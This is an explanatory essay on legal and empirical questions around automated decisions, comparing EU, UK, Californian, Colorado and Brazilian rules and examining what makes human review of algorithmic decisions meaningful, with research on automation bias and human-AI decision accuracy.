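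The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It is less certain whether recital 38 was kept unchanged. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers the mandate's changes on pseudonymised data, research, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention automated decisions. Other parts of the text had also changed since the summer. In April the presidency had dropped a provision on the lawful basis for using personal data in AI, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing the Austrian privacy group noyb, reports that governments approved a version of it in October.

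Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when the Parliament has a position, and it had none when the Council finished. According to noyb's account in The Paypers, most members of the centre-right European People's Party have leaned towards looser rules, centre-left members have tried to keep the law as it is, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. In March the heads of government asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, a deadline that now looks ambitious. For now, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

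### The United Kingdom's reform

The UK went further than the Commission proposed to go. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22A keeps roughly the old scope, covering significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". To automate most of these decisions, however, the controller no longer needs a contract, a statute or explicit consent. Any ordinary lawful ground for using the data is enough, except the listed "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime.

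In return the controller must put four safeguards in place under Article 22C:

- give people information about the decisions it has taken about them;
- let them make representations;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest the decision.

Under the duty to inform, a British benefits office would have to tell all 725 claimants about the decision, including the 485 it had wronged. But Article 22C sets no deadline and does not require the controller to hold the decision back while it considers a challenge. An office could send an accurate letter, stop the rent money the same day, and still comply.

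The old ban, with exceptions, still applies to sensitive data. Under Article 22B, a controller that relies even partly on information such as health, ethnic origin or religion may not take a significant decision by software alone without the person's explicit consent, unless two conditions are met. The decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. The ban applies if the British office uses medical records to screen disability benefits, but not if it uses income records to screen housing support.

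Drawing the line at medical data seems odd. Misuse of medical data is a serious wrong in itself, which is a good reason to guard it more closely. But the harm of a mistaken suspension depends on what the claimant loses, and a family can lose its home over a typing error in an income record as easily as over an error in a medical one. A rule based on the size of the loss, or on how hard it is to undo, would serve its purpose better, though organisations would find it harder to apply in advance.

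Much depends on how ministers and regulators define the terms. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, and which effects are significant. The data protection regulator published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In October it called for evidence on AI agents, software that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. Agents fit somewhat awkwardly under a rule written for single decisions. An agent handling a benefit claim might request a bank statement, reject it as illegible and close the file when no better copy arrives. It isn't obvious which of these steps is the significant decision that the office must tell the claimant about.

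### California, Colorado and Brazil

California's rule falls between the two. Under regulations its privacy agency finished in 2025, a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions must notify people beforehand and let them opt out. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet these duties. The opt-out comes before the decision, like the European safeguard, but the person affected has to act first, as in the UK, so anyone who ignores the notice gets the automated decision.

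The business can avoid offering the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the result. Certain hiring decisions and the allocation of work and pay are also exempt, provided that the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Most large firms will presumably prefer the appeal, because an opt-out requires them to keep a second, manual process for an unknown number of people. If so, Californians will in practice have a right to challenge decisions afterwards. The rules bind only businesses of a certain size or kind, so they would not cover the benefits office, which is a public body.

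Colorado's legislature passed a broader AI act in 2024. It covers "high-risk" systems that are a substantial factor in consequential decisions, including those on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and essential government services, so a system can be covered even if a person signs off on the final decision. After an adverse decision, the act requires the organisation using the system to give reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in the spring of 2026 they were considering a narrower replacement. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of what a right to challenge can contain than as a guide to what firms in Colorado must do.

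Brazil lets people challenge automated decisions but does not guarantee them a human reviewer. Article 20 of its general data protection law, which has applied since 2020, lets people request a review of decisions taken solely by automated processing that affect their interests, including decisions about credit and employment. The version that Congress passed in 2018 required a natural person to conduct the review. The government removed that requirement, Congress tried to restore a form of it, and the president vetoed the attempt in 2019. Article 20 does not ban such decisions in advance, and it does not stop a controller from answering a request by running software again. For the 485 claimants, a second run on the same data with the same threshold would produce the same 485 suspensions. This kind of review can help only if the claimant can submit new information.

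### The case for each rule

Cost is the main argument against a ban, and it is stronger for some organisations than for others. If the law made a large platform have a person look at every fraudulent listing before removing it, the platform would either stop removing them or hire people to click through them. A lender that had to pay staff to read every small application might stop offering small loans. The benefits office can't make the same argument, because a modest team could read its flags. The comparison must also include the work that a right to challenge shifts to other people. If an office saves a caseworker's salary by making 485 claimants a month chase their own money, the claimants do her work instead, and many of them will do it worse than she would.

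Speed often helps the person affected. An applicant who gets a loan in a minute is better off than one who waits a week for a loan officer, and emergency relief can be of little use if it comes late. This is a good reason to automate approvals, but a much weaker one for automating refusals and suspensions, where speed usually benefits the organisation at the person's expense. Some of the 240 ineligible claimants, though, will have misreported their income by mistake, and every further month of payments adds to a debt that the office may later collect from them. A quick suspension might be kinder to them than a slow and careful review, but a quick letter warning them of the problem would do as well without stopping their payments.

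Defenders of automation also point to consistency. The software applies one threshold to everybody, whereas two caseworkers may treat the same file differently, and one of them may be prejudiced. Consistency matters in public administration, but its value depends on the rule being applied, and this threshold wrongly stops about 485 payments every month. Scattered human errors are no better for the people who suffer them, though they are less likely to fall on the same group each time. Whether a caseworker would remove more errors than she introduced is an empirical question, and if she would not, the case for a ban would be much weaker.

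However, a ban also protects people who don't complain. Under a ban, the 388 claimants in the example above who did not complain would have kept their money without knowing that they were ever at risk. A better complaint form or the British duty to inform would reduce their number, but neither would bring it to zero, since the people least able to complain (because they are ill, read the language badly, or are afraid of the office) are probably over-represented among those on benefits. Lawmakers could also let anyone who challenges a suspension keep receiving money until the office has decided, a rule known as suspensive effect, but this would help only the 97 who complain.

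The choice also depends on whether the harm can be undone. Even if the office repays three missed months in full, the claimant may already have lost their flat. The decision should wait for a person where a loss grows quickly and later correction does not repair it. A challenge afterwards is probably enough where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. An organisation's ability to recover its own losses matters too. The office can try to reclaim an overpayment from someone whose name and address it has. A bank usually cannot recover money it has lent to a fraudster, so it has a stronger case for stopping the loan first and hearing the applicant's challenge afterwards.

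A ban on solely automated decisions may also tempt organisations to pretend that a person decides, because the cheapest way to comply is to have a clerk sign the output. The British reform reduces this temptation but does not remove it. By permitting such decisions, it lets an organisation admit that the software decides and then deal with complaints. But the four British safeguards also apply only where there is no meaningful human involvement, so a controller that adds a clerk and persuades the regulator that her involvement is meaningful escapes both the duty to inform and the duty to hear a challenge. The Colorado act of 2024 avoided this by covering any system that is a substantial factor in the result. Under both the European and the British rules, the claimant's protection still depends on what the person who signs has actually done.

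## What makes human intervention meaningful

Suppose the benefits office hires a caseworker to examine its 725 flags each month, and keeps paying the claimants until she decides. Whether its suspensions are still solely automated depends on what she can do with a flag and what she actually does. The main European test is in the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines on automated decisions, last revised in February 2018. Under these guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's results and has no actual influence on the outcome, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight counts only if it is more than a "token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data.

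AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from the Spanish data protection authority, starts from the 2018 passage and adds criteria on the reviewer's independence, diligence and working time. The Dutch authority published a longer draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), for consultation in March 2025 and the final guidance that July. The conditions in these texts overlap and can be grouped into six: authority to change the outcome, competence, information beyond the score, time, freedom from pressure to agree, and a chance to act before the harm is done.

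### Authority and competence

A reviewer has authority if she can change the outcome when she decides that it should change. Without authority, she can find a typing error in an income record and still be unable to keep the payment from stopping. The AEPD gives the example of a prisoner whose parole file includes a software prediction of his risk of reoffending. A prison officer who only carries out the judge's decision can change neither the prediction nor the decision, so her involvement adds no meaningful human intervention.

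Someone with formal permission to change a decision must also know how to do so. In an example from the Dutch draft, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has told her how to make changes in the system. Authority over the system as a whole can also be missing. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

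A competent reviewer knows both the rules of the decision and the weaknesses of the software. According to the Dutch draft, a reviewer with no insight into the software would have to redo the whole evaluation to judge its result. For the caseworker at the benefits office, the most useful fact is that two-thirds of the flags are wrong. If she knows only the supplier's error rate, she will probably presume that each flagged claimant is ineligible and be wrong about most of them. The draft cites an Austrian court ruling that a controller must train and instruct its reviewers not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

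An old objection to this condition is that organisations install software because it does a job better than their staff, and then ask the staff to check it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) and concluded, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Nobody can redo a calculation over thousands of data points in their head, but the caseworker can check whether the income record belongs to this claimant and whether the claim meets the conditions in the statute, which the software only estimates. The objection is more serious for a forecast, such as a borrower's probability of default, because the reviewer has no rule that would give her the right answer independently.

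### Information, time and pressure

A reviewer who sees just a score can only repeat it or guess. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the examples of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud and an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer who can open the file will often recognise either quickly. The authority thinks a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to take such things into account.

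Sometimes the missing fact is not in the file, and the reviewer has to ask the claimant. Uber could not show the Amsterdam court that its team had asked drivers. But the Dutch draft warns that a request for more information can significantly affect a person. An office that called all 725 claimants to an interview would burden 485 people who had done nothing wrong, so it is better to ask only where the file leaves a real doubt.

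The other conditions have little practical effect if the reviewer doesn't have enough time. The AEPD gives the example of an employee who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, and calculates that she would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute. At the benefits office, one full-time caseworker with 35 flags a day has about thirteen minutes for each, which may be enough for a simple income check but not for a disputed household. Neither authority sets a minimum time. The Dutch draft says that no ideal length of time exists because it depends on the context, but it warns against daily targets.

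Pressure to agree with an algorithm can come from managers, colleagues or the way an organisation assigns blame. Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the result. But their handbook said the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer warning that staff who corrected a profile would have to explain themselves to the ministry. According to the Dutch draft, advisers rarely overrode the algorithm. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

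An organisation can create this pressure without intending to. If the caseworker clears a flag and the claimant turns out to be ineligible, the mistake is attributed to her, but if she confirms a wrong flag, the mistake looks like the software's and may go unnoticed unless the claimant complains. Confirming is therefore safer for her, whatever the file contains. The AEPD also mentions limits on how many results a reviewer may dispute, and an organisation's reluctance to question a system it has paid for.

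Reviewers still need supervision, since they make mistakes and have prejudices of their own. Under the Dutch draft, the organisation should assess their work without punishing them for a mistake, yet incorrect decisions may have consequences for them. The draft does not fully resolve this tension. One plausible way to do so is to hold caseworkers responsible for skipping the steps of a proper review, but not for reaching a conclusion that later proves wrong.

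### Before the payment stops

The AEPD requires that the reviewer can step in before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Its examples are access to a flight, an event or a gym, where the decision may take effect too quickly for anyone to review it. A traveller whom software turns away at the gate may get a refund the next day, but has still missed the flight. According to Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026), the British regulator's draft guidance similarly requires a reviewer to have the authority, the information and a genuine capacity to change the outcome before it takes effect.

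This condition is compatible with Article 22(3), which gives people human intervention after an automated decision, because the two provisions serve different purposes. A caseworker who examines a flag before the payment stops can take the suspension outside Article 22. If she examines it a week later, the suspension was solely automated and still needs a legal basis under one of the exceptions, and her review is a remedy for it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expressly rejects the view that intervention after the decision is enough to make automated profiling lawful in its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the notes attached to its letter to the Dutch tax administration.

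The authority applies the same standard of meaningfulness to both kinds of review. The caseworker needs authority, competence, information, time and freedom from pressure. After a suspension, though, the review needs to be quick, because a correct answer is much less useful if it arrives after the rent is due.

Checking a sample does not satisfy the timing condition for everyone. The EDPS points out that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect and misses errors in the cases not sampled. If the caseworker reviewed one flag in ten, about 650 claimants would have had no human intervention.

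### Where the definitions differ

Most of the definitions require the reviewer to have authority, understanding and information. They differ mainly in how far they cover the reviewer's working conditions. Under California's regulations, a person is involved in a decision if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Like the 2018 guidelines, this definition does not mention time or pressure. Arguably nobody can analyse a file in ten seconds, so a time requirement is implicit, but a business could more easily dispute an implicit requirement than an explicit one.

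The EDPS thinks an organisation should presume that a decision is automated if operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations. Under the 2018 guidelines, however, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the software's recommendation and takes account of other factors. These positions are compatible if the organisation can rebut the presumption, but they place the burden of proof differently. The EDPS says its paper does not offer a legal interpretation. The status of the Dutch guidance is also unclear to some of its intended users. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several respondents asked about it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced the final text, says it does not settle what a decision is or when its effects are significant.

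The British draft is most specific about hiring. Tech Times reports that the regulator considers the software to have made the decision if a manager sees only the candidates on an automated shortlist and lacks the time, information or authority to override it. The regulator also considers it unfair to review some candidates but not others at the same stage of hiring. A definition built around one reviewer and one case easily misses this requirement of equal treatment.

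Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems, requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's output, remain aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 14 is largely a rule about design, because reviewers can override a system only if its supplier has built in a way to do so.

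If a caseworker's review is meaningful, the decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, so the claimant no longer has the special rights in that article. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the system may still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision, as National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* notes for employment, and the duty to provide oversight continues. But the AI Act would not help the claimant if the office's software only applied rules that its staff had written, because such software generally falls outside the law's definition of AI.

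These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Sterz and colleagues (2024) give a more philosophical account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, on which the EDPS relies. They require the human overseer to have causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds roughly to authority, and access to knowledge covers competence and information. The EDPS describes self-control as agency, meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. This brings it close to authority and leaves out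 part of the idea, because a caseworker exhausted by her thirty-fifth file has as much power as she had in the morning but less control over her attention.

Fitting intentions are the most disputable of the four. The EDPS describes them as a commitment to reducing risks while considering everyone affected. It illustrates their absence with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically compared people's income records and sent them debt notices. Staff could in theory override the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. Regulators would treat this as a problem of pressure on staff.

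A caseworker who is under no pressure but believes that most claimants cheat could meet the conditions on authority, information and time and still look only for reasons to confirm each flag. The AEPD's criterion of diligence probably covers this case. But an office cannot see its employees' intentions, and a bored caseworker who examines every file properly serves the claimant as well as a committed one. Intentions seem to matter because they affect how people review files, so they make a poor separate condition for a legal test.

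### Four caseworkers

Suppose first that the office buys software that flags only ineligible claims. A careful caseworker opens each file, compares the records with the rules and confirms every suspension. All six conditions hold, so her intervention is meaningful on the Spanish and Dutch criteria, although she never changes anything. Under the EDPS's definition, oversight is meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. Her work would not count, because there is nothing to improve, and the same work could become meaningless just because the office bought better software. The EDPS has a separate term, "effective" oversight, for involvement that has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, and it would be clearer to make improvement a condition only of effective oversight.

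Now suppose the office keeps its old software and its caseworker never opens a file. She clears about two out of three flags by tossing a weighted coin. She has authority and uses it constantly, so she has the "actual influence on the result" that the 2018 guidelines require. But only about 324 of the 485 eligible people keep their payments, and so do about 161 of the 240 ineligible claimants. Two-thirds of the remaining suspensions are wrong, the same share as before she started. Her review fails the guidelines only because they also require her to consider the relevant data.

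A caseworker with full authority who spent ten seconds on each case would finish the month's flags in about two hours. In that time per case she might notice a misplaced comma, but she would not find out that an employer had reported somebody else's wages under the claimant's name. Her intervention would be meaningful only for errors visible at a glance, and otherwise she would just be signing off on the system's decision. The Dutch draft cites a researcher who concluded that social media moderators, who typically had a few seconds for each item, could hardly be called decision makers.

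The hardest case is a caseworker who has authority, training and plenty of time but sees the score before the file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that people tend to hold on to the first information they receive (anchoring), and that a red risk score can suggest fraud before anyone reads the file. Yet the law can hardly treat her review as token just because she saw the score first, since a recommendation normally comes before the decision about it, and she may still reason carefully from the file. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly scores influence reviewers, and the effect may differ between a reviewer's first month and her tenth.

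### Why the override rate is not enough

Regulators and managers often want a number for how meaningful human intervention is. The obvious candidate is the override rate, the share of automated outputs that reviewers change. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists this rate among the measures in the final Dutch guidance. The March draft called it only a starting point for further investigation.

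Let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong flags that the caseworker clears, and *f* the share of correct flags that she clears. The override rate *r* is then

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

A caseworker does her job well when *d* is high and *f* is low. Her override rate also depends on the quality of the software, so good and bad work can produce the same rate. At the benefits office, *e* is 485/725, or 67%. A perfect caseworker there, with *d* at 100% and *f* at zero, has an override rate of 67%. So does the caseworker with the coin, whose *d* and *f* are both 67%. A careful caseworker with flawless software has an override rate of zero, and so does a clerk who signs everything unread.

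According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show whether officers caught the system's errors. They could have caught every error if the system was wrong in 5% of cases, but they must have missed many if it was wrong much more often.

The rate is more useful if the office knows from another source how often the software is wrong. Since *f* cannot be negative, *d* can be at most *r* divided by *e*. If the caseworker changed only 2% of the flags while 67% were wrong, she cannot have caught more than about 3% of the wrong ones. A low rate can therefore prove that a review has failed, but no rate can prove that it has succeeded. Managers should not make the rate a target, because the easiest way to meet it is to change flags at random.

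### Would the answer have changed with the facts?

A better test is whether the caseworker would have answered differently if the facts had been different. Suppose she confirmed the flag on a file, and the wage records were then replaced with ones that show the claimant to be eligible, while the score stayed the same. Her original agreement depended on the facts if she would now clear the flag, but not if she would confirm it again. Her answer should not change if only the score changes, or only something irrelevant such as the claimant's surname.

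This test also helps apply the definition the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave the tax administration, under which intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, instead of the computer's, determines the consequences. When the caseworker and the software agree, it is hard to tell whose assessment determined the consequences. Under this test, the caseworker's did if different facts would have led her to a different answer and the office would have followed it. Of the six conditions, competence, information, time and freedom from pressure make her answer depend on the facts, while authority and timing make the payment depend on her answer.

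The careful caseworker who always agrees with the system passes the test, because her answer would change if the facts did. The caseworker who flips a coin fails, because her answers don't depend on the facts. The caseworker who has ten seconds for each file passes only for facts she can see in that time. The caseworker who sees the score first may pass to a greater or lesser degree. The office can measure this by showing caseworkers the same file with a high score and with a low one, and checking how often their answers follow the score.

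Something like this can be done in practice. The Dutch draft suggests that organisations introduce misleading data or outputs and check whether reviewers detect them. The benefits office could add twenty invented files to a month's flagged cases, ten eligible and ten ineligible. A good caseworker would clear nearly all of the eligible files and almost none of the ineligible ones, while the coin would clear about seven of each. Because the claimants do not exist, nobody's payment is at risk. Such tests would reduce trust somewhat, and the draft warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly.

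The test shows only how a caseworker generally works, and she may have been careless with one particular claimant's file. For that claimant, a court would need notes of what she checked, which is roughly what the Amsterdam court found missing in Uber's case. The test also doesn't assess the rules themselves, so a caseworker who accurately applies a cruel rule would pass. The Dutch draft warns that attention to the details of human intervention may hide the fact that a decision is inherently unethical.

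### The Spanish warning of 2026

The conditions are hard to apply to a system that is not yet in use. In September 2026 the AEPD announced that it had warned a company planning to use AI to analyse CVs, score applications and possibly rank them, both for recruitment and for internal moves. Europa Press' *La AEPD avisa que el uso de la IA en el análisis* reports that the company had told its staff about the tool but had not yet started using it. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the company said that the tool would make the first assessment of candidates more efficient, consistent and objective, that it did not analyse sensitive characteristics and underwent periodic audits, and that a person would always make the final decision.

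The AEPD replied that this person must be able to assess the score critically and reach their own conclusion. Whether Article 22 applied would depend on how the tool worked in practice and how much people were involved. The authority did not have to establish a breach, because a warning under the GDPR is a preventive measure, not a sanction.

The company's promise that a person decides establishes only who has authority. Recruiters with that authority might read every CV before looking at the score, or they might never reach the bottom of the ranking. In the second case, the British regulator would probably say that the software had rejected the people whose CVs nobody opened. No one had yet used the tool, so the AEPD had no override rate or case notes to show which would happen.

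Recruitment decisions are also harder to test than benefits decisions. A statute defines who is eligible for a payment, but nothing comparable defines the best applicant, so there may be no fact that should reverse a recruiter's answer if it changed. The Dutch draft describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership but begins to doubt herself because software gave the candidate's cover letter a 9. She may still be right, even though she cannot express her impression as neatly as a score. The company could still run a partial test before launch. For example, it could give recruiters old applications with altered scores and check whether their shortlists follow the scores, or remove a required qualification and check whether they notice.

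On 7 October the AEPD published further guidance that refers to the warning. Reviewers must be able to depart from the score, or Article 22 may still apply. An organisation must document its periodic audits and make them open to verification. It must also look for proxies, variables that stand in for a sensitive characteristic, as a postcode may for ethnic origin. A Spanish company is responsible for a tool even if its corporate group developed it centrally, a point that the employment lawyer Gloria Pire also makes in *«Lo decidió el sistema» ya no es una respuesta* (2026). Central development can limit a reviewer's authority, since a recruiter in a Spanish subsidiary may be free to ignore a score but have no way to get the group to correct the tool.

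The guidance also recognises that the AEPD may have had incomplete information about the company's plans. The warning still applies in that case, and the company cannot use the gaps as a reason not to comply. It has to adapt the measures to its own system and be able to show that they work. For human review, this means recruiters should record their reasons from the first vacancy.

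## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

The criteria for meaningful intervention describe what a reviewer needs in order to correct software. Legislators have mostly taken for granted how often reviewers who have all of it correct the software, but this is an empirical question. Green (2021) argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that taking the answer for granted was a serious mistake. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. He wants more public control over whether a government uses the algorithm at all.

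### Green's argument

According to Green, governments hope algorithms will be accurate and consistent, but fear their errors, biases and inability to adapt to unusual circumstances. Having a person check each output seems to offer the benefits without the risks. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend such checks on public-sector algorithms, and sorted them by their main principle. They are 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

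| What the documents emphasise | Number | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does | 20 | In high-stakes public decisions a person usually has the final say already, and a nominal reviewer is enough to escape the rule |
| Human discretion | 14 | People who are free to depart from an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines it precisely, and the elements they mention rarely improve decisions |

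From this he argues that governments justify using algorithms by saying that a person will correct their errors, while most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably. The policies therefore do little to reduce the harm, make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and shift the blame from the leaders who chose an algorithm to the front-line staff who work with it.

His complaint about definitions is somewhat weaker than it was in 2021, because the Dutch and Spanish authorities have since published fairly detailed criteria. The claim about people's abilities matters more. A caseworker could have authority, time and the whole file and still miss most of the errors, and no definition can settle whether she would.

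### Following software and resisting it

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output when other information should make them doubt it. It produces two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker at the benefits office who confirms one of the 485 wrong flags makes an error of commission. She can hardly avoid errors of omission on the 60 ineligible claims that the software misses, because nobody gives her the unflagged files.

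Experience does not seem to protect reviewers from the machine's errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. Researchers in an experiment like this know the right answer for every image, so they can isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, but they cannot tell how many errors radiologists would miss in a clinic, where wrong suggestions may be much rarer and a missed tumour has real consequences.

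Green also reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were, and that Detroit police arrested a man based on a match that was plainly wrong. According to research Green cites, training and explicit instructions to verify an automated system reduce automation bias somewhat but do not remove it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, describes an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could neither identify incorrect recommendations nor improve on them.

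People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. American judges often depart from risk scores, and Green argues that they usually do so for the worse. In several jurisdictions they frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The evidence on race is more convincing. A high detention rate alone cannot show that judges were wrong, because nobody learns whether a detained person would have committed a crime if released. Different treatment at the same score is much harder to defend, although a judge may know things about a defendant that the score leaves out.

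Reviewers therefore sometimes trust the machine too much and sometimes too little. Automation bias lowers both *d* and *f*, the shares of wrong and correct flags, respectively, that the caseworker clears, while algorithm aversion raises both. In the experiments Green reviews, the gap between *d* and *f* is usually small because people are poor at judging which outputs to trust.

### When a person adds accuracy

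*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Its search for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers, and the 74 it included reported 106 experiments and 370 results. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, so that an experiment on medical images can be compared with one on loan applications.

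People working with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). That gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If accuracy were all that mattered, the organisations in these experiments would on average have done better to use only the person or only the machine, whichever was more accurate.

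Suppliers prefer to quote the comparison between people using the tool and people working alone. But *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that someone who always copies an AI more accurate than she is will also do better than she would alone. Staff can therefore make better decisions with the tool without ever catching one of its errors.

The average also combines opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that varied the task but kept the same screen, participant pool and AI accuracy.

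| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors people caught. In 100 bird images the AI got 27 wrong. With people involved, the number of right answers rose from 73 to 90, so people corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%, and more if they also spoiled some right answers. On hotel reviews the number of right answers fell from 73 to 69, so participants spoiled at least four right answers, plus one more for every error they fixed.

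Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement. Simple arithmetic probably contributes too. If a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, a reviewer who can choose only between two answers raises accuracy only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If a lender's software is right about 900 of every 1,000 refusals, a loan officer who catches 20% of the 100 wrong ones corrects 20 decisions. If she also reverses 20 of the 900 correct refusals, just over 2%, her review adds nothing to accuracy. At the benefits office, where 485 of 725 flags are wrong, a caseworker who catches 20% of the wrong flags corrects 97. She would have to clear 97 of the 240 ineligible claimants, or 40%, to cancel out those corrections. At the same catch rate, the more accurate the software is, the smaller the share of its correct decisions a reviewer can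 reverse before her mistakes outnumber her corrections.

Applying the average of −0.23 to the office would therefore be a mistake. The office's flags are right only a third of the time, and a caseworker who compares wage records with the statute should easily do better. The finding is more troubling for forecasts, such as a credit score that predicts default better than any loan officer can. In those cases, a reviewer is likely to make the decisions less accurate unless she has information that the software lacks.

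The pooled average describes a very mixed collection of experiments, since about 98% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between them and not sampling error. Some experiments used doctors, others used students or people recruited online, and most used the researchers' own platforms and tasks. Still, in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does. Accuracy also gives every error equal weight. An office that considers a wrongly stopped payment worse than an undeserved one might reasonably keep a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy but saves many eligible people from suspension.

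### Professionals with a biased adviser

Legislators also expect reviewers to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with people who do such work for a living. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. They then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men.

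In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals played the role of employers and lenders. Participants chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some had no help, some had the fair AI, and some had the generic AI. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

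The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, despite the warning. They generally did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they saw algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

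The generic AI nevertheless changed the results. On their own, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, it became a preference for men, and Italians also lost out. A 55% rate of agreement did not keep the discrimination out, because a slight push against women in each choice adds up over thousands of choices, while disagreements for assorted reasons tend to cancel out.

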